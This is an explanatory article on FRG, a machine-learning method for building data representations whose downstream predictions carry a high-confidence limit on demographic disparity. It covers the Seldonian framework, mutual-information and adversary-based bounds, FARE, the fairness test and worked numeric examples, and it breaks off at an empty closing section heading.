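# FRG: learning fair representations with high-confidence guarantees

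## What FRG promises and how it follows from the Seldonian framework

FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees) is a machine-learning method that converts records about people into vectors of numbers, which other parties can use to make predictions. The user sets a limit on how differently those predictions may treat two groups, such as men and women, and chooses how often the method may exceed that limit. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) introduced FRG in the preprint *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. Both versions apply the Seldonian framework, a general recipe that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) set out in *Preventing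 undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.

### The producer's problem

A data producer might train one model that compresses text, images or application forms into vectors, then release the vectors to data consumers such as a lender, an employer and a clinic. Language models such as BERT and GPT-4 are already used this way to classify text. The producer does not know what the consumers will predict. If the vectors contain information about race or gender, any consumer's predictions can depend on it, whether or not anyone intended that.

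Deleting the race or gender column from the data does not help much, because other columns correlate with it. In the United States, race correlates with zip code and name, as Thomas and colleagues point out, so a model that isn't given a person's race can still base its predictions on a reasonable estimate of it. Since at least 2013, when Zemel and colleagues published an early method, researchers have therefore tried to train representations that contain little information about group membership. If this succeeds, the producer does the work once and every consumer of the representation benefits.

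The *sensitive attribute* S is the group membership on which predictions should not depend, and X is everything else on a person's record. A *representation model* with parameters φ takes X and S and produces a vector Z, the *representation*. A *downstream predictor* τ is any model that someone later trains on Z, for any task; it takes Z as input and gives a yes or a no, Ŷ = τ(Z). Its *demographic disparity* is the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions:

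ΔDP(τ, φ) = |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|

With more than two groups, it is the largest difference between any pair of them.

Take an invented representation so crude that Z can only be one of three codes:

| Code | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

A lender who approves everyone with code C accepts 20% of women and 40% of men, a disparity of 0.20. A clinic that invites everyone with code B for a check-up invites 30% of each, a disparity of zero. Disparity therefore depends on the predictor, so a statement about the representation has to cover the worst predictor anyone could build on it. In this example, a predictor assigns yes or no to each of three codes, so only eight predictors are possible, and none has a disparity above 0.20.

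Luo and colleagues call a representation model *ε-fair* when no downstream predictor on any task can have a disparity above ε. The three-code model is ε-fair for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.1.

This measure does not account for whether the predictions are correct. If 40% of men and 20% of women would repay a loan, a perfect predictor has a disparity of 0.20, so a representation that is ε-fair at 0.1 rules it out. The same conflict arose in one experiment on census data, where Luo and colleagues set ε to 0.2, below the gap between men and women in the true income labels.

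### The Seldonian framework

An ordinary learning algorithm searches a set of models for the one with the best score. A user who wants fair predictions can either add a penalty for unfairness to the score, which requires choosing the penalty's weight, or restrict the search to fair models, which requires knowing which models are fair. Thomas and colleagues considered both too much to expect of a doctor or a hiring manager. Their Seldonian framework places the fairness requirement on the algorithm instead, which makes the algorithm's designer responsible for meeting it.

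In their notation an algorithm is a function a that takes a dataset D and returns a model a(D). The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour g, scaled so that any value above zero is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure δ. The designer must then find an algorithm that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The data D are the only source of randomness in this expression. The model that the algorithm returns varies with the sample it receives, but any given model either has g ≤ 0 or does not, so it is not useful to call a fixed model "95% safe". The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who reasons about the future in probabilities.

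Design takes three steps. The designer first sets the goal of maximising some measure of an algorithm's usefulness subject to one or more constraints of the form above, each with its own g and δ. The designer then creates an interface that lets users specify what they consider undesirable, perhaps by typing a formula or by marking past records as good or bad. Finally, the designer builds an algorithm that works for any g the interface allows. The algorithm must satisfy the constraints, even if it is not the most useful one possible.

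FRG takes its structure from the regression and classification algorithms that Thomas and colleagues built, which split D in two. *Candidate selection* uses the first part to train a single model that should perform well and looks likely to pass the safety test. The *safety test* uses the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns *No Solution Found* (NSF). Candidate selection must not use the second part, because a model fitted to the test data would tend to look better on that data than it is.

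NSF counts as acceptable behaviour by definition. It is the right output when data are scarce or when no model can meet two of the user's requirements at once. After an NSF, an organisation can keep using a procedure that already works. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable for applications that need a new decision regardless.

How much data the safety test needs depends on how it computes the bound. Suppose the second part of the data yields m independent estimates of g, with mean ḡ and standard deviation s. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

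ḡ + b·√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where b is the width of the range in which the estimates can fall. It holds for any distribution within that range, and the price is a wide margin. Student's t-test gives

ḡ + t·s/√m

where t is a constant that depends on δ and m. This is usually much tighter, but it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which for real data is only roughly true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *Seldonian* if it satisfies its constraints outright and *quasi-Seldonian* if its guarantee rests on reasonable but false assumptions like this one. In a synthetic hiring problem with δ = 0.05, their Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not. The t-test version needed around 10,000, and its failure rate also stayed under 5%. FRG's published experiments use the t-test.

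### The grade-prediction experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance-exam scores. They defined a model as undesirable if its average prediction errors for men and women differed by more than 0.05 grade points, and set δ to 0.05. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. Three variants of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm kept the gap at 0.03 or less and always returned a model, though their overall prediction errors were somewhat larger. The ordinary penalty method left a gap of 0.26 with one weight and 0.04 with another, which illustrates the difficulty of choosing weights.

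The guarantee here was that the errors would stay within 0.05 of each other with approximately 95% probability. The regression experiment is weaker evidence about that probability than its size suggests, because its 43,303 training sets each left out only one student and were therefore nearly identical.

The classification experiment is a better check. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0. At each of several training-set sizes, Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training sets, ran the algorithms on each, and used other students' records to count how often the resulting classifiers violated their fairness constraints. They repeated this for five definitions of fairness. Two compare the groups' rates of positive predictions, by ratio (disparate impact) or by difference (demographic parity). The other three compare false negatives (equal opportunity), false positives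 (predictive equality) or both (equalized odds). The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers kept their failure rates below the 5% limit throughout. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, exceeded it, and with small training sets they often failed even on definitions they were built to enforce. When training data were scarce, the Seldonian algorithms returned NSF more often and were sometimes less accurate.

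Thomas and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of principle. They say that the Seldonian framework neither gives machines a sense of morality nor prevents undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. For example, a user who constrains only disparity by gender gets no guarantee about disparity by race.

Hoag, Kostas and colleagues later packaged the approach as software in *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the framework to training language models, and *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to cooperation between agents.

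### From a fair classifier to a fair representation

One of the five constraints in the grade experiment was demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.15. Its g was the classifier's demographic disparity minus 0.15. FRG starts from the same expression and makes two changes. What the algorithm returns is now a representation model φ instead of a predictor, and g covers every predictor that anyone could put on top of it:

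g(φ) = sup_τ ΔDP(τ, φ) − ε

Here "sup" is the supremum, in effect the largest value over all downstream predictors τ. An algorithm a gives a 1 − δ confidence ε-fairness guarantee if and only if Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. When the algorithm returns NSF, g is zero by definition.

The formula does not include downstream tasks because disparity depends only on the predictions and the groups, not on the correct answers. A formula that covers all predictors therefore covers all tasks, and the producer can check it without labels from consumers. The formula does assume that every task concerns the same population as the training data and that predictors take only Z as input. The guarantee does not cover a lender who uses the applicant's gender or zip code alongside the vector.

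The supremum makes the problem hard. The 2019 safety test dealt with one existing predictor. It could run that predictor on held-out records, count the positive predictions in each group and bound the difference. FRG's safety test, which its papers call the *fairness test*, has to bound the disparity of predictors that nobody has built yet. With three codes one can list all eight rules, but with vectors of real numbers there are infinitely many. Testing a few predictors gives only a lower bound on the largest disparity, since another predictor might do worse. Searching for the largest disparity on the held-out sample can overestimate it, because a flexible enough rule can memorise which vectors belong to women and reach a disparity of 1 on that sample, even if Z contains no information about gender in general. The 2023 version avoids this by using a bound based on mutual information, a measure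 of how much information Z contains about S, while the 2025 version trains an adversary to stand in for the worst predictor.

### What 1 − δ is a probability of

If 1,000 producers each draw their own training data from the same population and each run FRG with ε = 0.08 and δ = 0.1, FRG guarantees that, on average, no more than 100 of them will release a model on which some predictor could exceed a disparity of 0.08. The 90% confidence level refers to runs of FRG, not to people, predictions or predictors. Every predictor stays within the limit on an ε-fair model, but the guarantee doesn't cap how far a predictor can exceed the limit on a model that is not ε-fair.

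The definition counts NSF as fair, so the 1 − δ guarantee applies to all runs, not just those that return a model. Luo and colleagues sometimes put this more loosely, as if any model the algorithm learns had at least a 1 − δ probability of being ε-fair. In an extreme case with δ = 0.1, 900 of 1,000 producers receive NSF and the other 100 all receive unfair models. The inequality holds with equality, but every released model is unfair. Anyone judging FRG's output therefore needs the NSF rate as well as δ. If FRG returns a model in at least 90% of runs, as it did in the 2025 experiments, at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, of the released models can be unfair.

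Earlier methods did not let the user set these two numbers. Several came with proofs that some quantity limits the disparity of every downstream predictor, but they estimated that quantity from the training and validation data, and overfitting could make the estimate too low. FARE (Jovanović et al., 2023) gives a certificate that holds with high probability on new data, but the user finds out what limit it supports and cannot choose ε in advance.

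The 2023 preprint let the user choose ε and δ. Xintong Wang and Przemyslaw Grabowicz joined the original three authors for the 2025 paper, which kept the definitions almost unchanged. It replaced the bound on the worst predictor because the available theoretical bounds were typically too loose to certify a representation that was still useful for prediction.

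## Bounding the worst possible downstream predictor

The most important decision in using FRG is which of its two bounds on the worst downstream predictor to use. The 2023 version limits mutual information, which is mathematically sound but makes the representation nearly useless for prediction. The 2025 version uses an adversary instead and keeps the representation useful, but its guarantee holds only if no other predictor could be more unfair than the adversary.

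### The largest disparity is a distance between groups

Suppose there are two groups, and let p₁(z) and p₀(z) be the distributions of Z in each. A predictor answers yes for some set of vectors, so its disparity is the difference between that set's probability under p₁ and under p₀. The difference is largest when the set contains exactly the vectors that are more common in group 1. This gives

sup_τ ΔDP(τ, φ) = ½ ∫ |p₁(z) − p₀(z)| dz

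The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Another invented representation has two equally common codes, a and b. Group 1 makes up 45% of the people with code a and 15% of those with code b, so it makes up 30% of the population. In group 1, 75% of people have code a (0.225/0.30), compared with 39.3% in group 0 (0.275/0.70). A predictor that predicts yes only for code a therefore has a disparity of 0.357, the largest possible for any predictor on these codes.

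The equation above gives demographic disparity as a function of total variation. Luo and colleagues set total variation aside in both papers because, they write, they know of no such function. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) state the same relation using an adversary's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy on the two groups. The best possible balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the total variation distance, and no predictor's disparity exceeds twice that accuracy, minus 1.

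The main obstacle is estimation. In the 2025 experiments, Z has 50 or 100 dimensions, so practically no two people share a vector, and counting can't show how common a given vector is in each group. Jovanović and colleagues note that both the distance and the best adversary are hard to estimate accurately.

### The 2023 bound: mutual information

Mutual information, I(Z;S), is zero when Z and S are independent, and then every predictor has zero disparity. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, worked out what a small positive amount allows. For every downstream predictor,

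I(Z;S) ≥ ψ(ΔDP(τ, φ))

where ψ is a function that rises with disparity. If I(Z;S) is no larger than ψ(ε), no disparity can be larger than ε. For two groups, with π as the share of people who have S = 1, the function is

ψ(Δ) = (1 − π)·f(πΔ) + π·f((1 − π)Δ)

f(V) = max{ ln((2 + V)/(2 − V)) − 2V/(2 + V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 }

For more than two groups it is ψ(Δ) = f(αΔ), where α is the share of the smallest group.

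The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. I(Z;S) equals the average KL divergence of each group's distribution from that of the whole population, weighted by group size. Toussaint showed in 1975 that a KL divergence is at least f(V), where V is the integral of the absolute difference between the two distributions. Group 0 differs from the whole population by π times the difference between the groups, and group 1 by 1 − π times that difference, which gives the two terms of ψ. Finally, no predictor's disparity can exceed the V between the two groups.

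I(Z;S) is itself intractable, because computing it means averaging over everything else in people's records. The 2023 version therefore uses a larger quantity that Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, derived. Their kind of model does not assign each person a fixed vector. It draws Z at random from a distribution q_φ(Z|X,S) that depends on the person's record. The bound measures how far these distributions are, on average, from a fixed reference distribution p(Z), for which FRG uses a standard normal:

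Ĩ₁(Z;S) = E[ KL( q_φ(Z|X,S) ‖ p(Z) ) ]

This is easy to compute for each person. The whole chain is then

ψ(sup_τ ΔDP) ≤ I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;S) + I(X;Z|S) ≤ Ĩ₁(Z;S)

and the fairness test checks, with a margin for sampling error, whether Ĩ₁(Z;S) ≤ ψ(ε).

A limit on Ĩ₁ restricts the information Z contains about S, but it also restricts I(X;Z|S), the information Z contains about the rest of the record once S is known. A lender or clinic needs this second kind of information. Song and colleagues pointed out this problem when they introduced the bound, and Gupta and colleagues later called the bound very loose.

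### How strict the limit is

The Adult dataset covers about 41,000 people from the 1994 US census. The larger gender group makes up 66.8% of them, so π = 0.668, which gives a ψ(0.2) of about 0.0044 nats and a ψ(0.08) of about 0.0007. The answer to one evenly split yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats, so at ε = 0.2, Z may reveal less than 1% of that amount about a person's entire record. When Luo and colleagues ran FRG with this limit, disparities stayed near zero, far below the allowed 0.2, and predictions were correspondingly poor.

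The problem gets worse quickly as ε shrinks. For small ε, ψ(ε) is close to π(1 − π)ε²/2, so halving ε cuts the information limit to about a quarter.

Some of this strictness is avoidable. Gupta and colleagues' proof bounds disparity by V, but V is twice the total variation distance, so disparity can be at most V/2. Correcting this raises the limit to ψ(2ε), about four times as large, without weakening the guarantee. In the two-code example, I(Z;S) is 0.055 nats. The original function gives ψ(0.357) ≈ 0.013, while the corrected one gives 0.054, almost the actual value. Neither FRG paper makes the correction. For ε = 0.2 on Adult, it would raise the limit to only 0.018 nats, which is still a tiny allowance for all the information Z may carry about S.

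Luo and colleagues attribute more of the problem to ψ than their evidence supports. They cite a plot by Gupta and colleagues in which a disparity of about 0.15 occurs with I(Z;S) ≈ 0.035, whereas ψ(0.15) is about 0.0025, and conclude that keeping disparity under 0.15 requires only I(Z;S) ≤ 0.035. But the plot shows only the disparities measured on particular representations. A different representation with 0.035 nats, such as one with two equally common codes, can have a disparity of about 0.28 on the same population. Most of the slack that remains after the correction lies between I(Z;S) and Ĩ₁.

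Other computable bounds on I(Z;S) also have problems. Moyer and colleagues' 2018 bound omits an unknown constant and depends on how well a second model can reconstruct X from Z, so its distance from the true value is hard to estimate. Gupta and colleagues' own bound compares each record with others from the same dataset. Luo and colleagues found that this tends to underestimate I(Z;S), in which case the result is no longer an upper bound. Song and colleagues' second bound uses an adversary, and Luo and colleagues rejected it for a reason that is also relevant to the 2025 version.

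### The practical adjustment

To get useful representations, the 2023 paper loosens the test to

Ĩ₁(Z;S) ≤ ψ(ε) + γ + υ

Here γ stands for the gap between ψ(ε) and I(Z;S), and υ for the gap between I(Z;S) and Ĩ₁. If both numbers were no larger than the true gaps, passing the test would still imply ε-fairness. Nobody knows the true gaps, so Luo and colleagues estimate their sum from other models:

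1. They train many models on the candidate-selection data with L-MIFR, Song and colleagues' method, and keep those whose measured disparity is at most ε but not far below it.
2. They sort these models by Ĩ₁ and, among those with the lowest values, choose the one that gives the best predictions on a downstream task.
3. They use that model's Ĩ₁ as the new limit. If no model has a disparity of ε or less, FRG returns NSF.

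For ε = 0.08, this produced a limit of 0.32 nats on Adult and 1.18 nats on UTK-Face, a set of 23,700 face photographs with five ethnic groups.

| Dataset and ε | Strict limit ψ(ε) | Corrected limit ψ(2ε) | Adjusted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0.2 | 0.0044 | 0.018 | none |
| Adult, 0.08 | 0.0007 | 0.0028 | 0.32 |
| UTK-Face, 0.08 | 0.000016 | 0.000065 | 1.18 |

The adjusted limit on Adult is about 450 times the strict one. On UTK-Face the ratio is about 73,000, because the smallest ethnic group makes up only 7.1% of the data and ψ shrinks with the square of that share.

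Luo and colleagues state that the formal guarantee is lost. FRG still ensures with high confidence that Ĩ₁ is at most 0.32, but this no longer implies that disparity is at most 0.08, because the gap varies between models and the model that FRG trains may have a smaller gap than the L-MIFR models used to set the limit. The chain of inequalities through ψ now rules out nothing. On Adult, ψ(1) is about 0.11, which is below 0.32, so the limit allows even a representation that separates men and women perfectly. The corrected function excludes only disparities above about 0.83. Most of a typical model's 0.32 nats may well be information unrelated to gender, but the test does not require this.

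Luo and colleagues defend the adjustment by comparing it to using Student's t-test on non-normal data, which often works well without a strict guarantee. The comparison is generous, because a larger sample usually makes the t-test's normality assumption more accurate but does not make one model's gap a reliable guide to another's. Every comparison with other fair-representation methods in the 2023 paper uses the adjusted limits, so none shows how FRG compares with them when its guarantee is intact.

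### The 2025 bound: an adversary

The 2025 version bounds disparity directly. It relies on a simple identity for two groups and yes-or-no predictions. Let r₁ and r₀ be the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Then

Cov(Ŷ, S) = E[ŶS] − E[Ŷ]·E[S]
= πr₁ − π(πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀)
= π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀)

Since Var(S) = π(1 − π), dividing gives

ΔDP(τ, φ) = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S)

Var(S) does not depend on the predictor, so the predictor with the largest disparity is the one whose predictions have the largest absolute covariance with S. An adversary that reliably predicts the opposite of S is therefore as harmful as one that reliably predicts S. For more than two groups, Luo and colleagues apply the same identity to each pair of groups.

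Bounding the disparity of every downstream predictor then reduces to finding the one with the largest disparity. FRG calls an adversary *optimal* if no other predictor on the same representation has a larger disparity. Given an optimal adversary, the fairness test only has to bound that adversary's disparity on held-out data, as the 2019 safety test did for a single predictor. Neither ψ nor Ĩ₁ loosens this bound.

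In practice FRG trains a neural network to predict S from Z and treats it as optimal. If another predictor would be more unfair, the test bounds too small a value and may pass an unfair model. This error can't be detected from the held-out data, which measure only how the trained adversary performs on new people. An adversary that memorises its training data does badly on the held-out data, which makes the representation look fairer than it is. The 2025 paper assumes an optimal adversary, along with independent samples and normality. That first assumption makes FRG quasi-Seldonian in the terms of the 2019 framework, even if the user replaces the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality.

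### The argument over trusting an adversary

Song and colleagues described this choice in 2018. They recommended Ĩ₁ to users who value true guarantees over informative representations, and their adversary-based bound to users who can accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit of a perfect adversary. They also showed that adding the adversary's error to the second bound makes it valid again, but users cannot measure that error.

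Luo and colleagues rejected the adversary-based bound in 2023 because a weak adversary would make the estimate of the mutual information I(Z;S) too low. The 2025 paper repeats the objection in an appendix, but its main method has the same problem, since a weak adversary also makes its estimate of disparity too low.

They reply that the theoretical alternatives are too loose to certify a useful representation. They also consider FRG's test more reliable than ordinary adversarial training because its adversary is trained separately from the representation model, whereas ordinary training pits the two against each other. Separate training does help, since the test adversary may find what the earlier one missed. The looseness of the old bound is a reason to want a new one, but it doesn't show that the new one holds.

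Some evidence suggests that adversaries miss a lot of sensitive information. Gupta and colleagues examined representations from two earlier adversarial methods on the Adult dataset. A classifier trained directly on the vectors could not predict gender, but one of the same design predicted it easily after standard scaling, which shifts and stretches each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1. The vectors therefore still contained information about gender. Adding a similar normalisation inside the adversary during training made little difference.

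Those methods gave each person a fixed vector, and Gupta and colleagues found such representations particularly prone to the problem. FRG's experiments draw Z at random, so the result may not apply to them. But candidate selection also trains FRG's representation to keep an adversary's disparity low, so training again favors representations that hide information from that kind of adversary. A user can reduce the risk by training several different adversaries on the candidate-selection data, with and without scaling, and using the strongest in the fairness test.

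### A good guesser can be a bad adversary

Even a perfectly trained model can fail to be an optimal adversary if the test uses the wrong output. In the two-code example, the true probability of belonging to group 1 is 0.45 for code a and 0.15 for code b. Standard classifier training aims at these probabilities. There are at least three ways to turn them into predictions:

| Adversary's output | Average in group 1 | Average in group 0 | Disparity |
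|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The raw probability | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.107 |
| 1 if the probability exceeds 0.30, otherwise 0 | 0.750 | 0.393 | 0.357 |

Both probabilities are below one half, so an adversary that guesses the more likely group always answers 0. This gives it the highest possible accuracy, 70%, but it shows no disparity and is therefore useless as a test. The worst predictor answers 1 whenever group 1 is more common than in the population, so its threshold is the base rate, 0.30. An adversary trained to maximise covariance with S would learn the same rule.

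The shortfall grows as representations become fairer. Suppose a representation of the Adult population has two equally common codes and a true largest disparity of 0.08. The larger gender group then makes up about 70% of one code and 63% of the other. An adversary that predicts the more likely gender makes the same prediction for everyone, so it shows no disparity, and one that outputs raw probabilities shows a disparity of about 0.006.

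Whether this affects FRG depends on its implementation. For two groups, the 2025 paper does not specify which of these outputs enters the fairness test. For more than two groups, it describes softmax outputs, which are probabilities. Anyone relying on FRG's guarantee should check which output the public code uses before interpreting a passed test.

### FARE's way around the problem

FARE avoids both the loose bound and the adversary by allowing Z to take only finitely many values. Its representation model is a decision tree, which sorts people into leaves through tests on their records. Everyone in a leaf gets the same vector. Training favours leaves that separate people by their label in a prediction task while keeping the groups well mixed.

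With k leaves, the best adversary is no longer something to search for. In each leaf it picks the group that is over-represented there, and its balanced accuracy is

Σᵢ Pr(zᵢ) · max{ Pr(S=0|zᵢ) / 2Pr(S=0), Pr(S=1|zᵢ) / 2Pr(S=1) }

For the two-code example, this is the average of 0.750 and 0.607, which is 0.679. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.357, the total variation distance again.

All of these probabilities are proportions that one can estimate by counting. Jovanović and colleagues bound them in three steps, using training data for the overall group shares, held-out validation data for the group shares within each leaf, and test data for the average over leaves. The first two steps use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact for proportions, and the last uses Hoeffding's inequality. They divide the allowed probability of error, 5% in their experiments, among the steps. The result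 is a number T such that, with 95% confidence, every downstream predictor has a disparity below T. This bound does not assume normality or an optimal adversary.

The representation loses detail because a downstream predictor cannot distinguish between people in the same leaf. Adding leaves preserves more differences between people, but puts fewer people in each leaf, which widens the intervals and raises T.

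FARE does not let the user choose T in advance, but a producer who can accept representations limited to a finite set of vectors could use T as a fairness test, returning the model if T ≤ ε and NSF otherwise. With the error probability set to δ, this test would give the guarantee that FRG aims for, and it would not rely on an adversary. Luo and colleagues did not use this approach because they consider a finite set of values too restrictive for general representation learning.

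## Running the algorithm, from data split to accepted model

To run FRG, a data producer chooses ε and δ, splits the data, trains a candidate, tests it against a separately trained adversary, and gets back either the candidate or NSF. The 2023 version works the same way but needs no adversary, because it can compute its bound Ĩ₁ directly from each person's record.

### Choosing ε and δ

ε limits the difference between two rates, not their ratio. A predictor that selects 10% of men and 2% of women has a disparity of 0.08, so it satisfies ε = 0.08 even though it selects men five times as often. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US test for hiring procedures, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here it is 20%. Luo and colleagues cite this rule as an example of group fairness in law, but FRG does not enforce it.

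Limiting the gap in selection rates to ε guarantees the four-fifths rule only when the higher rate is at least 5ε, because the gap is then no more than a fifth of that rate. For ε = 0.08, the favoured group's rate must be at least 40%. An employer who selects 10% of that group would need ε = 0.02. Since the producer doesn't know the consumers' selection rates, no ε above zero is small enough for all of them.

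The rule's future is uncertain. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued one. Employers could still be liable for disparate impact after rescission, as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

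δ is easier to choose. Luo and colleagues use 0.1 in their main experiments. On the Adult census data they also tried values from 0.01 to 0.15 and found little difference in predictive quality. A smaller δ does require more held-out data.

### Splitting the data

FRG randomly splits the data into D_c, for candidate selection, and D_f, for the fairness test. In the 2025 experiments, D_f was 10% of the training set. The Adult dataset has 41,034 people, and 60% of them were in the training set, so D_f had about 2,460 people and D_c about 22,160.

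A larger D_f narrows the test's margin of error but leaves less data for training. The test compares people in pairs, one from each group, so the size of the smaller group limits the number of pairs. In Adult, about a third of the people belong to the smaller gender group, so D_f yields about 817 pairs.

### Training a candidate

The published experiments use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder q_φ turns a person's record into a probability distribution and draws the vector Z from it. The decoder p_θ tries to reconstruct the record X from Z and S. Candidate selection looks for the parameters that

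maximise E[ log p_θ(X|Z,S) ] − KL( q_φ(Z|X,S) ‖ p(Z) )

subject to Û(φ, D_c) ≤ 0

The first term is larger when the decoder reconstructs records well. Because the decoder receives S separately, Z doesn't need to contain S to reconstruct them. The second term keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution, p(Z). The second term's average over people is Ĩ₁, which the 2023 version limits. The 2025 version still penalises Ĩ₁, but a representation can have a high Ĩ₁ if it reconstructs records well enough to offset the penalty.

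Û is a forecast, made with D_c, of the bound that the fairness test will compute. To handle the constraint, FRG adds it to the training loss:

L(θ, φ; λ) = −E[ log p_θ(X|Z,S) ] + KL( q_φ(Z|X,S) ‖ p(Z) ) + λ·Û(φ, D_c)

The nonnegative Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily L penalizes breaking the constraint. Training adjusts θ and φ to lower L and adjusts λ to raise it. λ grows while Û is above zero, which gives fairness more weight, and shrinks once Û falls below zero, which shifts weight back to reconstruction. The user therefore doesn't have to guess a penalty weight.

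In the 2025 version, each round of training has three parts:

1. The adversary takes between 1 and 10 gradient steps towards predicting S from the current vectors. It continues from its previous state, because training a new adversary for every candidate would take too long.
2. FRG computes Û from the adversary's predictions on D_c.
3. FRG updates the encoder, the decoder and λ.

The 2023 version skips the adversary's update and computes Û from Ĩ₁ and its limit. Both versions also work with other representation models, such as contrastive models. If the producer has labels for one downstream task, the 2025 version can add a prediction loss for that task to L, but this brought no significant improvement on Adult or on a set of health records.

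Running the algorithm also requires choosing step sizes, the number of training rounds and the starting value of λ. Luo and colleagues looked first for settings that kept disparity within ε, then for those with the fewest NSFs, then for the best predictions. They required a minimum step size and at least 100 passes through the data, because a model that has barely trained can produce random vectors, which are fair but useless. They compared settings on the fairness-test portions of extra datasets they created for tuning. A producer with only one dataset should set aside part of D_c for tuning, since tuning on D_f would invalidate the test.

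### Testing the candidate

When training ends, the candidate φ_c is fixed. FRG trains an adversary on the candidate's vectors for D_c, then runs both models on D_f. For two groups, the test proceeds as follows:

1. Pair each person from one group with a person from the other, and subtract one adversary's answer from the other. With yes-or-no answers, each pair gives −1, 0 or 1.
2. From the m differences, compute a confidence interval [c_l, c_u] for the true difference between the groups' rates, with an error probability of δ/2 on each side.
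3. Compute U = max(|c_l|, |c_u|) − ε. The candidate passes if U ≤ 0.

Suppose, as an invented example of Adult's size, that there are 817 pairs and δ = 0.1, and that the adversary answers "1" for 52% of one group and 50% of the other. The average difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.707. The t-interval's margin is

1.647 × 0.707 / √817 ≈ 0.041

so the upper limit is 0.061. The candidate passes at ε = 0.08 and fails at ε = 0.04. Hoeffding's inequality, with differences that span a range of 2, gives a margin of

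2 × √( ln(2/0.1) / (2 × 817) ) ≈ 0.086

and an upper limit of 0.106, so the candidate fails at both values. In fact, no candidate could pass at ε = 0.08 with this margin, even if its measured disparity were zero.

A producer can use the same formulas to calculate how much data they must hold out. The table gives the smallest number of pairs that allows a candidate to pass if its measured disparity is zero and the adversary outputs 1 for half of each group.

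| ε | δ | Pairs, t-test | Pairs, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 210 | 940 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 850 | 3,700 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 2,100 | 6,600 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 3,400 | 15,000 |

The published test is stricter than it needs to be. Luo and colleagues split δ between the two ends of the interval to cover differences in either direction. But the true difference has only one sign, so it can exceed only one of the two limits, and the actual error probability is at most δ/2. Allowing an error of δ at each end would still be valid and would reduce the t-test's margin in the example from 0.041 to 0.032.

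With more than two groups, the test becomes much stricter. FRG estimates how often the adversary predicts each group for members of each group, so five groups produce 25 rates. It computes a confidence interval for each rate with an error probability of δ/25, then takes the largest gap between one group's upper limit and another's lower limit. In the Income dataset, which sorts Californians by marital status, the two smallest groups each make up about 2% of the data, or roughly 230 people in D_f. If the adversary predicted the same group for half the members of each, the margins of error on those two rates alone would add up to about 0.19. Luo and colleagues used values of ε from 0.16 to 0.48 on this dataset, compared with 0.04 to 0.16 on the two datasets with two groups.

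### Why a failed candidate gets no second try

When a candidate fails, FRG returns NSF and stops. Training another candidate with a new random seed and testing it on the same D_f would give an unfair model another chance to pass by luck. This is the multiple comparisons problem. If each of ten unfair candidates had a 10% chance of passing and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 65% of the time. Reusing D_f makes the tests dependent, but the general upper bound on the error probability is still the sum over all tests. Here that sum is ten times 0.1, or 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

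Using fresh held-out data for each attempt doesn't solve this, because the chances of error still add up. A producer who wants up to ten attempts can set that limit in advance and test each candidate with δ = 0.01. The tests can all use the same D_f, as long as the producer learns only that a candidate failed and not by how much. The smaller δ widens the margin from 0.041 to 0.064 in the example above, so the candidate that passed at ε = 0.08 now fails.

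A failed test can still be useful. If the candidate in the example fails at ε = 0.04, the producer can report, with 90% confidence, that the adversary's disparity is at most 0.061, which a consumer may find acceptable. But training a new model with a looser ε and testing it on the same D_f counts as a second attempt.

### Why the guarantee holds

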